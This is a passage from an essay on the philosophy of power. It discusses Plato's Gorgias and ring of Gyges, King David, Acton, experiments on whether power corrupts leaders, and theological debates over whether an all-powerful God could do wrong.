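Even if every step is sound, Socrates has connected power only with knowing one's own good. As Barney stresses, "good" here means good for the agent, not morally good. A king who committed a murder after judging correctly that it would benefit him would be doing what he wanted. Socrates can deny that this king has real power only by showing that wrongdoing always harms the wrongdoer, which he tries to do next.

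Polus says that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but he admits that doing wrong is more disgraceful. He and Socrates agree that fine things are pleasant or useful, or both, and that disgraceful things are painful or bad, or both. So if doing wrong is more disgraceful, it must be more painful or worse. It is not more painful, since Archelaus felt less pain than the boy in the well. It must therefore be worse, and Polus agrees that nobody would choose the worse thing.

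Socrates then argues that just punishment cures an unjust soul as medicine cures a sick body. A criminal who escapes punishment is like a patient who hides from the surgeon for fear of the knife. Archelaus, who has escaped it completely, is the most wretched of all. Polus finds this very strange but admits that it probably follows from what he has already said.

Polus gave way too easily. Socrates had said that a body may be beautiful because it pleases the people who look at it. By the same reasoning, wrongdoing might be disgraceful because it is bad for the victims, or for the city that has to live with it. Polus could have agreed that murder is more disgraceful than being murdered in this sense and still thought that Archelaus had gained a great deal from his murders.

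Callicles, the host, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He says that Polus was too ashamed to say what he really thought, and should never have admitted that doing wrong is more disgraceful than suffering it. Callicles thinks this is true only by convention. By nature, he says, suffering wrong is more disgraceful because it is worse, and a man who cannot defend himself is no better than a slave. He argues that the weak majority make the laws and teach the strong from childhood to be content with equality, like people taming young lions. He cites the Persian king Xerxes, even though the Greeks defeated him, as someone who invaded Greece solely on the principle that the stronger should have more.

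*Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* supports Callicles' view that Polus lost because he still happened to care about honour, and that a young man without shame would have conceded less. Callicles' ideal is a man who lets his appetites grow as large as possible and has the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Socrates compares such a life to filling a leaking jar. He argues that a soul, like a house or a ship, is good when it has order, and that justice and temperance are the order of a soul. Someone who enjoys satisfying his appetites will want a stronger reason to stop than a comparison with houses and ships.

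Callicles could still accept part of what Socrates says about power. His ideal man needs intelligence, so he too could call the king who trusted forged letters a fool. But he and Socrates disagree about what is good for a person, and until they settle that, they cannot agree on whether Archelaus is powerful in Socrates' sense.

Better technology would not have helped the deceived king. With faster messengers and a poison that works at once, he would have killed his adviser before anyone could expose the forgery. He would have been better able to carry out his intentions, and he would still have lost his throne. Socrates has good reason to say that such power is not worth envying. But it is still power over the adviser, who dies whether or not the king gets what he wants. Knowing one's own good is therefore necessary for a power worth having, but not for power over other people. And unless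 wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, a ruler could know his own good and still be unjust.

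## What power does to the people who hold it

Archelaus murdered his way to the throne of Macedonia, so being king did not make him a murderer. King David of Israel is a harder case, because being king may have made him worse. As a fugitive he twice spared his enemy King Saul when he could have killed him, but as king he had one of his own soldiers killed to hide that he had slept with the man's wife. This section tests the claim that a person's character stays the same as their power grows. If the claim is true, people could safely give any amount of power to a good person, and their only problem would be finding one.

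### The ring of Gyges

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon complains that Thrasymachus gave up his defense of injustice too soon. Glaucon restates the case, though he says he does not believe it, because he wants to hear a proper answer. On this view, the best thing is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst is to suffer wrong with no means of revenge. People too weak to get the best and avoid the worst agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it, and they call their agreement justice. Anyone strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to join.

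Glaucon supports this with a story about an ancestor of Gyges, a man who worked as a shepherd for the king of Lydia. After an earthquake opened the ground, the shepherd climbed down and found a hollow bronze horse with a corpse inside. He took a gold ring from the corpse's hand. At the shepherds' monthly meeting he happened to turn the ring's setting towards his palm, and the others began to talk about him as if he had left. He experimented until he was sure that turning the setting inward made him invisible. Then he got himself sent to the palace as a messenger, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the kingdom.

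The ring is a pure case of technological power because it works for whoever wears it. It only prevents detection, but Glaucon thinks this is enough to let a man live among others "as the equal of a god".

He then imagines two such rings, one on a just man and one on an unjust man, and claims that both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked. He calls this a great proof that nobody is just willingly. He adds that people would privately think a man who refused to use the ring a great fool, and would praise him in public only for fear of being wronged themselves.

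Glaucon's thought experiment is weak as proof because he supplies the result himself. But its design is good because it gives the same power to two men of different character, so any difference in how they then behaved would have to come from the men.

Plato's reply takes several books, and McAleer explains in *Plato's 'Republic'* that Socrates first has to show that a soul has the same structure as a city. Socrates divides the soul into reason, spirit (the source of anger and ambition) and appetite. In Book IV of the *Republic* he describes injustice as a civil war in which one of these parts seizes power that does not belong to it. As he did with Polus, he compares vice to a disease, which a thief with the ring still has even if he escapes the courts. He also says that just acts produce justice in the soul and unjust acts produce injustice, much as healthy and unhealthy things affect the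 body. If so, the shepherd became a worse man each time he used the ring to do wrong.

Plato's argument addresses whether using the ring of Gyges would be good for someone, not whether he would use it. People who know that drinking is ruining their health still drink. Plato can answer that a just man would not want to steal, because reason rules in him, but that leaves open how many such men there are. Plato also has to explain the patient embezzler, who keeps his appetites under strict control for years. His soul looks orderly, so Plato has to say that his reason only serves his greed.

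### Kings and their critics

Herodotus's *Histories* (3.80, translated by A. D. Godley, 1920) describes a debate among Persian nobles who had just overthrown a usurper. Otanes argued against having another king, because the power to act with impunity would give even the best man on earth "unaccustomed thoughts". He thought that the good things around a king make him insolent, and that everyone is envious from birth. A king therefore resents his best subjects and enjoys the company of the worst, Otanes said. He is angry with people who admire him moderately, and just as angry with those who admire him without limit, because he thinks they are flatterers. Otanes proposed that the people should fill offices by lot, hold officials to account and deliberate in public.

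The law of the king in Deuteronomy 17:14–20 allows a monarchy but limits it. The king must not acquire many horses, many wives or a great deal of silver and gold. He must write his own copy of the law and read it all his life, so that he does not come to think himself better than his fellow Israelites. Horses pulled war chariots, so the law restricts his military technology as well as his luxuries. These limits apply even to a king God has chosen, which suggests that the writer did not think choosing a good king was enough.

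According to 2 Samuel 11–12, King David saw Bathsheba bathing, sent messengers to fetch her and slept with her while her husband Uriah was away fighting in David's army. When she became pregnant, David called Uriah home so that people would think the child was Uriah's. But Uriah refused to sleep in his own house while his comrades were camping in the field. David then sent him back carrying a letter in which he ordered the commander to put Uriah where the fighting was hardest and withdraw, and Uriah was killed.

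The prophet Nathan told David a story about a rich man who had large flocks but took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David was furious and said the man deserved to die. Nathan told him, "You are the man," and David admitted that he had sinned. David could evidently still recognize injustice, but he had stopped looking for it in himself. Nathan also says that David acted in secret, but in this story no power can hide anything from God.

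David may already have had the same faults as a fugitive, but lacked the means to indulge them. He spared Saul, but he hoped to be king himself and so had good reasons not to teach his followers that one may kill kings. Sparing Saul therefore doesn't show that power later changed him.

Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote the most famous sentence on the subject in a letter of 5 April 1887, printed in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." People who shorten it to "power corrupts" leave out the word "tends". Acton was arguing with Mandell Creighton, who had written a history of the papacy, about how historians should judge popes and kings. Creighton thought they should start from a presumption that these rulers had done no wrong. Acton thought any presumption should go against rulers and grow with their power, because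 historians have to condemn those whom no court could try. He cited reports that Elizabeth I had asked a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III had ordered his minister to wipe out a Scottish clan.

Acton's examples cannot establish that power made these people worse. A village baker never has the chance to do what Elizabeth I did when she asked a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, so nobody knows whether he would have done the same in her place. Acton also wrote that great men are almost always bad, even when they have influence and no authority, which suggests that many of them were bad before they held office.

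### Change, reveal or attract

A bank promotes a clerk to branch manager, and two years later she steals money from the vault. The job may have changed her, because giving orders taught her to think the rules didn't apply to her. It may only have revealed her character, because she would have stolen earlier if she had had the keys. Or perhaps she applied for the job to get the keys, while her more honest colleagues were content to remain clerks. In each case managers would steal more than clerks, so we can't tell which explanation is right by counting thefts.

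Glaucon thinks power reveals character, while Otanes thinks it mainly changes character, though he also describes an inborn envy that power only lets out. His proposal to fill offices by lot would deal with people who seek power for bad reasons, since wanting an office would not help anyone get it.

Psychologists study power by assigning it at random. A researcher quoted in CU Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013) explained that a result from randomly chosen students would reveal "something about power itself" rather than about people with a drive to take it.

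Choosing managers by lot cannot show whether power changes character or reveals it, however, because the job also brings new temptations. One test would be to return a manager to her old job as a clerk. If power had changed her for the worse, she would behave worse than she did before her promotion, even with only a clerk's temptations. Another test is to measure people's honesty before promoting any of them. If power reveals character, the gap between honest and dishonest people should widen after promotion, but if it makes everyone worse, the honest ones should deteriorate too.

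### Simulated managers and real money

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis ran an early experiment on how power affects the people who hold it. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes how he had 28 business students each supervise a worker at a distance in a simulated task. He gave half of them powers such as raising the worker's pay, cutting it or transferring the worker. These students relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence their workers, while the others relied on it every time.

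Much of that difference was inevitable, since the other students had no powers to use, and there is nothing corrupt about offering a raise. But the students with powers also rated their workers lower, and only 35 per cent of them wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 per cent of the others. A supervisor can dislike a worker without being able to cut his pay, so this looks more like a change in the supervisors than a release of attitudes they already had. The students with powers were also more likely to attribute the worker's effort to outside causes such as pay, but someone who has just raised a worker's pay has some reason to think so.

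MacLellan found no published replication of Kipnis's study and tried a small one for his undergraduate thesis. The supervisors he gave powers used them in only one of 16 attempts, and he saw no obvious difference between how supervisors with and without powers rated their workers. His pilot is too small to overturn Kipnis's result, but that result also came from a small sample of 28 business students.

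Kipnis's supervisors had little to gain from behaving badly. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave leaders real money to divide. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. A leader could keep a default split, accept a little less so that a follower gained, or take more at the followers' expense. When a leader took more, the followers always lost six points for every five the leader gained. Leaders had either one follower or three, and some also had a fourth option that was far more profitable for them. With one follower and three options, the estimated chance that a leader would take more was 39 per cent. It rose to 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with the extra option and 78 per cent with both.

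In a second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and they announced this result to the participants. They then had 168 leaders make five decisions in each of three stages. They gave 72 of these leaders two more followers in the second stage and the very profitable option in the third. The estimated chance that a leader in this group would choose selfishly all five times rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 in the second and 39 in the third, while for the other leaders it stayed at about 14 per cent. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47 per cent of those with less power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power.

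Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of what a leader gets out of a choice:

$$U(x) = L + \ell x - c(p)\,\max(x - n,\ 0)$$

Here *L* is the money the leader starts with, *x* is how far he tilts the split his way, and *ℓ* is what he gains per step. The norm allows him to go as far as *n*. Each step beyond that causes him discomfort *c(p)*, which depends on his power *p*. He goes beyond the norm only if *ℓ* is greater than *c(p)*. The researchers assume that *c(p)* falls as power grows, which would mean that power changes the person, so that he feels less bad about the same wrong.

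If power only reveals character, *c* stays the same and the leader just has more to take. In the model, someone who would not break the norm for 50 points would then not break it for 150 either, because each further step would add more guilt than the extra points are worth to him. But guilt may come mostly from breaking the norm at all, and a student who thinks 50 points too little to feel guilty for may think 150 enough. The extra option would then only have revealed how much he needs to gain before he breaks the norm. In the second experiment, selfish choices clearly increased when leaders got this option, while the increase after they got more followers was small and statistically borderline. Leaders may also have found a selfish choice easier to accept with more followers, because it harmed each one less. It cut a single follower's payoff from 70 points to 10, but cut each of three followers'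 payoffs only to 50, and the leader gained 50 either way.

The personality measures suggest that power changes people. Students who scored high on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at first, but more power made them more selfish too. Selfishness grew most in powerful leaders with high levels of testosterone, which the researchers measured in saliva.

DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and a colleague came to a different conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they measured moral identity, roughly how much being a moral person matters to someone's self-image. People with a weak moral identity were more self-interested when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one were less so. This fits the idea that power reveals character. Marius van Dijke of Rotterdam School of Management and his colleagues similarly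 found that power made less selfish people more helpful at work.

The two teams measured different things. Someone can score high for honesty without thinking much about being moral, and feeling powerful differs from controlling other people's money. Bendahan and colleagues point out that many studies only ask people to imagine or remember having power, and that participants may guess what the researchers hope to see. Their own experiment is the better guide to how a new ruler will treat a treasury.

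### Replications and reviews

Striking first results in this field have tended to shrink in later studies. *When those who know do share* describes three experiments on whether powerful people keep useful information from their group. In the first, with 127 people, the corrupting effect of power was a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship. The correlation fell to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third and largest experiment. Bendahan and colleagues cited a 2012 finding that people of higher status behave less ethically. That finding concerned social class, which is not the same as power, and the last experiment in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* found no effect of class.

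*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers and 14,871 people. Overall, making people feel powerful for a moment had no significant effect on how much they helped others. This finding deserves more weight than any single experiment described here. An average near zero can still hide opposite effects, and the effect did vary with how visible the helpful act was to others. Glaucon's argument also depends on whether other people can see what someone does.

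Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, found across 154 papers that having actual power made people feel powerful, which made them bolder and less restrained, but also directly made them more restrained. This may be because a position of power brings duties and scrutiny as well as control. Another review, of more than 400 studies, found that power works more through emotion than through thought. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), the university's own report on that review, adds that power amplifies whatever traits leaders already have. That supports the idea that power reveals character more than the idea that it corrupts everyone.

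Some evidence also suggests that power attracts certain people. *Cheating at the Top* distinguishes holding power from dominance, a forceful and assertive way of dealing with others, and finds that dominance explains dishonesty more consistently. If dominant people also get more of the top jobs, as the researchers suspected, more people in those jobs will cheat even if holding power corrupts nobody.

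The best evidence that power changes people comes from a field experiment that its researchers describe on an LSE blog. They followed 108 managers for ten working days and, on half of those days, gave them an exercise designed to make them feel powerful. They then compared how the managers treated their colleagues on the two kinds of day, and considered the results largely in line with Acton. The managers had the same jobs and staff throughout, so neither ambition nor new opportunities can explain the difference. But a difference that varies from day to day is a change of mood rather than of character.

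### From the laboratory to the ring

The leaders in Bendahan's experiments had something like the ring, because their followers never learned who had taken their money. But the researchers had offered the selfish option and would pay leaders for choosing it, so a student could tell himself that he was only playing a game. The researchers made that excuse harder to believe by asking everyone beforehand what a responsible leader should do. The stakes were still tiny compared with those of the shepherd, who had to kill a man to gain a kingdom. In the second experiment, a selfish choice by a leader with one follower cost that follower about $1.20.

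Glaucon said that nobody would refuse, but of the 67 more powerful leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 13 refused it in all ten later rounds. He could fairly reply that a single choice could add at most three dollars to a leader's pay, which is too little to test whether someone is incorruptible. We can't tell from the experiment how many of the 13 would have given back the ring.

Nearly all of this research is about power over other people, so we can learn little from it about someone who gets a better drug or a faster machine but no power over others. No experiment described here followed people for years, or took their power away to see whether they recovered. The claim that character stays the same as power grows could therefore still be true if character means a lasting disposition. But it would be unwise to rely on that claim when choosing a ruler, because most of the students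 who had described how a responsible leader should behave did not behave that way once they had more power.

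## Whether a god could be all-powerful and not good

Lord Acton wrote that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but the popes and kings he was judging never had absolute power. A god who could do anything would not need anyone's help or fear anyone's revenge, so one might expect him to behave worse than any king. Many theologians have argued the reverse, that a being with unlimited power would be unable to do wrong. If they are right, unlimited power includes goodness, and an all-powerful evil god is logically impossible.

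### What the Greeks expected of their gods

Homer's Zeus rules by physical strength. He once hung his wife Hera from Mount Olympus for mistreating his son Heracles, as Bär recalls, and the other gods obey him partly because they know what he can do to them. In Euripides' play *Hippolytus*, Aphrodite destroys a young man because he refuses to worship her. Artemis loves him more than any other mortal but lets him die. She explains that the gods have a law against opposing one another's wishes, and admits that she would have broken it if she did not fear Zeus.

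Zeus is at his worst in Aeschylus's *Prometheus Bound*. He has recently overthrown his father, Cronus, and his servants Power and Force bring Prometheus to a crag to be punished for stealing fire. The smith god Hephaestus reluctantly chains him there because disobeying Zeus is dangerous. Hephaestus remarks that anyone who has just seized power has a hard heart, and Power tells him that nobody is free except Zeus. But Prometheus knows how Zeus will lose his throne and refuses to tell him. So this Zeus is a tyrant who lacks knowledge he badly needs and is far from all-powerful. Many modern scholars doubt that Aeschylus wrote the play. Gilbert Murray, in an introduction available from Project Gutenberg Canada, believed that he did, but reported that some critics found its condemnation of Zeus too blasphemous for so pious a poet.

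Xenophanes complained that the poets had made the gods thieves and adulterers. He said people imagine gods in their own likeness, and that if horses and oxen could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses and oxen. People who imagine gods this way will naturally give them human vices as well as human features.

Plato wanted to ban stories in which gods do harm. In the second book of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that a god is good, that nothing good does harm, and that a god therefore cannot cause anything bad. He accepts that this limits what the gods control. He thinks that bad things in human life far outnumber good ones, so the gods must be responsible for only a small part of what happens to us.

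In the tenth book of Plato's *Laws*, an unnamed Athenian attacks people who think they can bribe the gods with sacrifices. Such gods, he says, would be like watchdogs that let the wolves take some of the sheep in return for a share. He thinks that souls move everything in the universe, and that there are at least two kinds, one that does good and one that can do the opposite. Since power alone does not show that a soul is good, he relies on the orderly motion of the heavens to conclude that the best soul is in charge.

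The Stoics separated power from virtue more sharply. According to his critic Plutarch, Chrysippus held that Zeus is no more virtuous than Dion, if Dion is wise. Unlike Dion, Zeus can move the stars, but both are perfectly virtuous, and no one can be more virtuous than that. The Roman Stoic Seneca even gave the wise man one advantage, writing in a letter that a god is free from fear by nature, whereas the wise man owes this freedom to himself. Seneca's remark raises a doubt that later theologians had to face about whether someone who could not have done wrong deserves any credit for doing right.

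### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father, who tied up a labourer for killing a slave and left him in a ditch to die. Euthyphro defends the prosecution by pointing out that Zeus put his own father in chains. He says that what is pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it.

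People who believe in one God usually put the question in terms of commands. If an act is right because God commands it, God can never be in the wrong, but calling him good says very little, since he would have been just as good if he had commanded cruelty. If God commands an act because it is right, praising him means something, but he did not create the standard he meets. Abraham seems to take the second view in Genesis. When God is about to destroy Sodom, Abraham asks whether the judge of all the earth should not do what is just, as if he already had some idea of what justice requires.

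Many Christian philosophers say that God's own nature is the standard of goodness, so he neither invents goodness nor follows a standard outside himself. When asked whether cruelty would be good if God's nature were cruel, they reply that his nature could not be cruel. That may be true, but they still have to prove it to someone who doubts that an almighty being must be good.

### Three claims that do not fit together

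Suppose that a child who has done nothing wrong is standing at the edge of hell. Can God throw her in? Many Jews, Christians and Muslims have wanted to say all of the following:

1. God can do anything that it is possible to do.
2. It is possible to do wrong, for instance by throwing the child in.
3. God cannot do wrong.

If "can" means the same thing throughout, at least one of these claims is false. The problem comes from impeccability, which means being unable to do wrong. Somebody who says only that God never does wrong avoids it, because people don't do many of the things they are able to do.

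Anselm, an eleventh-century monk and later archbishop of Canterbury, asked in the seventh chapter of his *Proslogion* how God can be almighty if he cannot lie. He answered that being able to lie is a weakness. A liar can do what is bad for him and what he ought not to do, and the more he can do this, the more power misfortune and wickedness have over him. Anselm argued that we call this an ability only because we speak loosely, as when we say that a man sitting still is "doing" something.

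Two centuries later, Thomas Aquinas gave a similar answer in the *Summa Theologiae*. He defined omnipotence as the power to do whatever involves no contradiction. Murder involves no contradiction, so he had to explain why God cannot commit it. "To sin is to fall short of a perfect action", he wrote, and an almighty being cannot fall short. Morriston (2001), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, connects this with Aquinas's belief that people necessarily choose what they see as good. On that view, a sinner fails to get what he most deeply wants, much as Socrates said a tyrant does.

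This answer fits a man who lies because he has panicked. It fits the bribed engineer less well. She did wrong, but her bridge fell exactly when she meant it to, so she succeeded at what she was trying to do. To say that she failed at that too, Aquinas needs his theory that everyone is really aiming at the good. But that theory must also apply to other human wrongdoers, which would mean that people never knowingly choose evil, and many believers think that they do.

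Aquinas also considered Aristotle's remark that God can do bad things deliberately. He suggested that one could accept it if it meant only that God can do evil if he wants to. That might be true even though God cannot want to do evil, just as it is true that if a man is a donkey, he has four feet.

The American philosopher Nelson Pike rejected this in 1969, in "Omnipotence and God's Ability to Sin". Pendergraft, in *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*, reports his counterexample, "Jones has an ace in his hand if he wants to play it", which is false if Jones has no ace, whatever he wants. Likewise, if God has no ability to sin, it is false that he can sin if he wants to.

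Aquinas also suggested that God can do things that now seem evil to us but would be good if he did them. Pike objected that "good" would then have a special meaning when people applied it to God, and that God might not be good in the ordinary sense.

### Whether God has power over injustice

Muslim theologians argued about the same problem more than two centuries before Anselm. The Mu'tazilites, a school that developed in Basra and Baghdad, held that human reason can tell right from wrong and that God always acts justly. They agreed that God would never throw the child into hell but disputed whether he could.

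Abu l-Hudhayl, who died in about 841, held that God has the power to act unjustly and to lie, but that it is impossible that he ever would, because he is wise and merciful. His nephew and pupil al-Nazzam disagreed. He said that injustice comes only from someone who needs something or does not know better. Since God needs nothing and knows everything, al-Nazzam denied that God has the power to act unjustly.

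Al-Nazzam's answer has the awkward consequence that God's creatures can do things that God can't. Al-Baghdadi, a later theologian who opposed the Mu'tazilites, reported that on this view the child at the edge of hell could jump in, and the angels who guard hell could throw her in, but God could not.

Abu l-Hudhayl avoided that result but faced the question of what would be true if God used his power to punish an innocent child. Bishr ibn al-Mu'tamir, who led the Mu'tazilites of Baghdad, is said to have answered that the child would then have been an adult who had sinned and deserved it. His critics complained that this meant that God can be unjust, and that if he were, he would be just. Their complaint seems fair, because Bishr had described God punishing a guilty adult, and nobody had doubted that God could do that.

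Abd al-Jabbar, a leading Mu'tazilite of the tenth and eleventh centuries, had a better explanation of why a power might go unused. He argued that a man who can earn the same coin by telling the truth or by lying will tell the truth, if he knows that lying is wrong and has nothing extra to gain from it. God is always in this position, because he knows what is wrong and never needs to do it to get anything. This explains why God does not cheat people, but it explains less well why he could not be cruel, since a cruel man does not hurt people in order to get something else. Abd al-Jabbar would have to say that wanting others to suffer is itself a kind of need, which a being who lacks nothing could not have.

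Abu l-Hasan al-Ash'ari, who died in about 935, was a Mu'tazilite before he turned against the school. His followers told a story about why he left. He asked his teacher al-Jubba'i about three brothers, one who died a believer, one who died an unbeliever and one who died as a child. Al-Jubba'i said that if the child complained that he never had the chance to earn a high place in paradise, God would reply, "I knew that you would sin if you grew up." The unbeliever would then ask why God did not kill him as a child too, and al-Jubba'i is supposed to have had no answer. Whether or not the conversation took place, it shows the difficulty of the Mu'tazilite position that God must meet a standard of justice human beings can understand, which requires explaining how he meets it.

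In his *Kitab al-Luma'*, al-Ash'ari argued that people do wrong when they overstep limits set by someone with authority over them. Nobody has the authority to set limits for God, so nothing he does can be wrong. Al-Ash'ari said that God may even make children suffer in the next life, and that God would be just if he did.

On al-Ash'ari's view, God can throw the child into hell, and it would not be unjust. Al-Ash'ari preserves all of God's power and denies only that anything God does could be wrong. But he also answers the Euthyphro question by making acts right because God wills them, so calling God "just" doesn't rule out anything he might do. By the same reasoning, a villain with the same power and nobody above him would also count as just.

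Believers also lose a reason to trust what God says. Al-Ash'ari was sure that God will not punish believers for their faith, because God has said that he will punish unbelievers, and God does not lie. But al-Ash'ari could not say that God avoids lying because it is wrong, so he said that lying is impossible for God, as ignorance is. This again leaves something that an almighty being cannot do, and al-Ash'ari had to explain why it does not limit God's power.

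### What "God cannot sin" might mean

Pike thought Christians had confused several meanings of "God cannot sin". They might mean that nobody who sinned would deserve the title "God", just as nobody who marries is still a bachelor. This is true, but the holder of the title could still have the power to sin, just as a bachelor is able to marry. Or they might mean that the individual who holds the title lacks the power to sin, in which case he is not omnipotent. Or they might mean that he has the power but cannot bring himself to use it, as we say that a gentle neighbour could not hurt a cat.

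Pike preferred to say that God cannot bring himself to sin. He thought this gives believers complete assurance about what God will do without taking any ability away from him. But a God who is able to sin is not impeccable in the traditional sense. The British philosopher Peter Geach thought this was plainly unorthodox. He kept impeccability and called God "almighty" instead of "omnipotent", meaning that God has power over everything and nobody can thwart him, but not that he can do everything.

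Pike argued against defending God's omnipotence by saying that "God does wrong" is a contradiction and so leaves nothing for God to be unable to do. He invented Gid, a being who by definition makes only leather sandals. "Gid makes a belt" is then also a contradiction, so by the same reasoning Gid's failure to make belts would not count against his omnipotence. But a being who cannot make a belt is obviously not all-powerful.

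Flint and Freddoso (1983), in *Maximal Power*, tried to maintain that God is both omnipotent and impeccable, meaning unable to sin. Roughly, they counted a being as omnipotent if he can bring about whatever anyone could bring about, given what has happened so far, except for other people's free choices. For example, if Jones would not write to his wife if left free to decide, even an omnipotent being cannot get him to write to her freely, and Flint and Freddoso did not count this as a lack of power.

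One person can sometimes bring about another's free choice indirectly. A mother who wants her son to choose Rice Krispies can offer him only Rice Krispies and a cereal he hates. Flint and Freddoso used this idea to explain how a good God could have power over evil. He might create free people, knowing that one of them will torture a child, because the world as a whole will be better for their freedom. The torturer is to blame, but God has in a sense brought the torture about. Some things are too terrible for a good God even to permit. Flint and Freddoso argued that if a good God necessarily exists, those things are not really possible, so being unable to bring them about does not make him any less omnipotent.

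Their definition is also useful because they wanted it to assume no theology. They say that it neither requires an omnipotent being to be good nor rules out its being good. They were defending the belief that God is both omnipotent and good, but they did not claim that he is good because he is omnipotent.

Morriston was not persuaded that a God who can bring some things about only indirectly is all-powerful. If Morriston can bake a cake and you can only ask him to, he has more power over cakes than you do. Similarly, a God who can arrange for torture only through other people has less power over torture than the torturers do.

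### The being who can do more

Morriston restated the old problem in the language of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way that things could have been. He chose something so bad that nothing could justify it, all innocent creatures suffering malicious torture for ever, and called it E. Each of these claims then looks true:

- If God is necessarily good, there is no possible world in which he brings about E.
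- If God is omnipotent, he has the power to bring about E.
- If God has the power to bring about E, there is a possible world in which he does.

Together they imply that no being is both omnipotent and necessarily good. Morriston argues for the claim about omnipotence by imagining a being who has all of God's powers and can also bring about E. That being would be more powerful than God. But nobody could have more power than an omnipotent agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so God would not be omnipotent.

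Flint and Freddoso would answer that no such being is possible, because a good God exists in every possible world and would never allow E. Morriston replied by imagining a God who hates chiliagons (thousand-sided figures), exists in every possible world, and never allows anyone to make one. Chiliagons would then be impossible, but we would surely say that his aversion limits him. In *Omnipotence and the Anselmian God* (2001), Morriston added a God who is necessarily averse to rocks that float in the air. He thought nobody would call her all-powerful if she could not keep a ten-ton rock a mile above the ground for an hour.

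Senor (2006), in *God's Goodness Needs No Privilege*, answered the philosopher Eric Funkhouser's version of the comparison. The critic can imagine a being more powerful than a good God and infers that such a being is possible. But a believer can imagine a God who necessarily exists and is both good and the most powerful being in every possible world. If that God is possible, a more powerful being is impossible. Senor thinks the believer's argument is at least as strong as the critic's. He adds that our imagination is a poor guide to what is possible in matters so far from ordinary life.

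Morriston replied that he was asking what "all-powerful" means, and that we can test a word's meaning even on cases that turn out to be impossible. If the most powerful possible being could not lift a rock, we would naturally conclude that nothing could be all-powerful. This seems right about the word's meaning, but it does not show that the good God whom Flint and Freddoso describe could have a stronger rival.

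### Whether being unable to choose is a lack of power

Morriston thought Pike's idea that God could do evil but can't bring himself to was more promising. To assess it, he distinguished two kinds of power. Someone has *conditional power* over a result if she would bring it about if she chose to. *Basic power* is the power to make that choice. Pike's God has conditional power over everything, including E, but lacks the basic power to choose E.

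Senor thinks conditional power is all that matters. He imagines a childhood horror has left him unable to touch anything hot pink. He can lift a hundred-pound grey stone, but not a pink one of the same weight. The stone's colour does not weaken his muscles, so he says he has the power to lift the pink stone and lacks only the will. By the same reasoning, God has the power to stab an innocent child, although he cannot will it.

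Morriston used almost the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. He imagined a being who could make a purple shirt if she chose to, but whose irrational aversion to purple prevents her from ever choosing to. He thought it obvious that she is not omnipotent. Senor and Morriston seem to be measuring different things, Senor a being's strength and Morriston what the being could actually end up doing. The man who is afraid of pink is as strong as anyone else, but he would be no help to a farmer who needed to clear a field of pink stones.

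Morriston then described a demon who can do whatever God can do if he chooses to, but who can choose only evil. The demon can easily torture children, but he cannot bring himself to create a sunset or a symphony, or to make a baby smile, unless some greater evil requires it. Morriston judged that the demon is a slave to his own wickedness and so not all-powerful. By the same reasoning, a God who can choose only good should not count as all-powerful either.

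If power is the ability to achieve what one intends, the demon has complete power, because he achieves everything he intends. So does a God who can intend only good. Complete power in this sense is compatible with both perfect goodness and perfect wickedness. If complete power also requires the ability to choose anything at all, neither the demon nor this God has it. Someone who could do evil but never does could still have it, and so could someone who does evil whenever he likes.

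### Mawson's reply

Mawson (2002) rejected the comparison between God and the demon in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*. He revived Aquinas's idea that being able to choose evil is a liability, but he did not accept that wrongdoers must be ignorant or weak-willed. In his example, Mr A wants to leave his wife for another woman without losing half his money in the divorce, so he takes his wife sailing, pushes her overboard and collects the insurance. Mr A knows that this is wrong, and no passion overwhelms him. He weighs the wrongness against the money and decides that the money matters more.

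Mr A did wrong because he could not get what he wanted otherwise. Mawson argued that an omnipotent being is never in that position, because he can achieve any reasonable end without doing wrong. Doing wrong anyway would mean acting against the balance of reasons, and being able to do that is not a strength. In his view, God is also omniscient and perfectly reasonable, so he necessarily does what is good. Mawson concluded that "Absolute power perfects, necessarily", reversing Acton's claim that absolute power corrupts.

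In this argument, power removes only the temptations that come from needing something. Mr A wanted his wife to drown only as a means to an end, and with unlimited money he might have let her live. But someone who wanted to see her drown for its own sake would have to harm her to get what he wanted, however powerful he was. Mawson has to say that such a wish is never reasonable, and that a perfectly reasonable being would not act on it. The god's goodness then comes more from its reasonableness than from its power.

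Morriston answered in *Are omnipotence and necessary moral perfection compatible?* (2003) and again in *Power, liability, and the free-will defence* (2005) that an ability need not be good for its owner to count as a power. He argued that choosing is always an exercise of power, even when the chooser would be better off without it. Socrates and Polus had agreed that power is good for whoever has it, and Mawson's argument depends on much the same assumption.

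Morriston also thought Mawson had conceded too much. Many believers explain evil by the free-will defence, which holds that God lets people do wrong because the freedom to choose between good and evil is so valuable. But if God is better off without the ability to choose evil, people would presumably be better off without it too. God could then have made people who were free but unable to do wrong.

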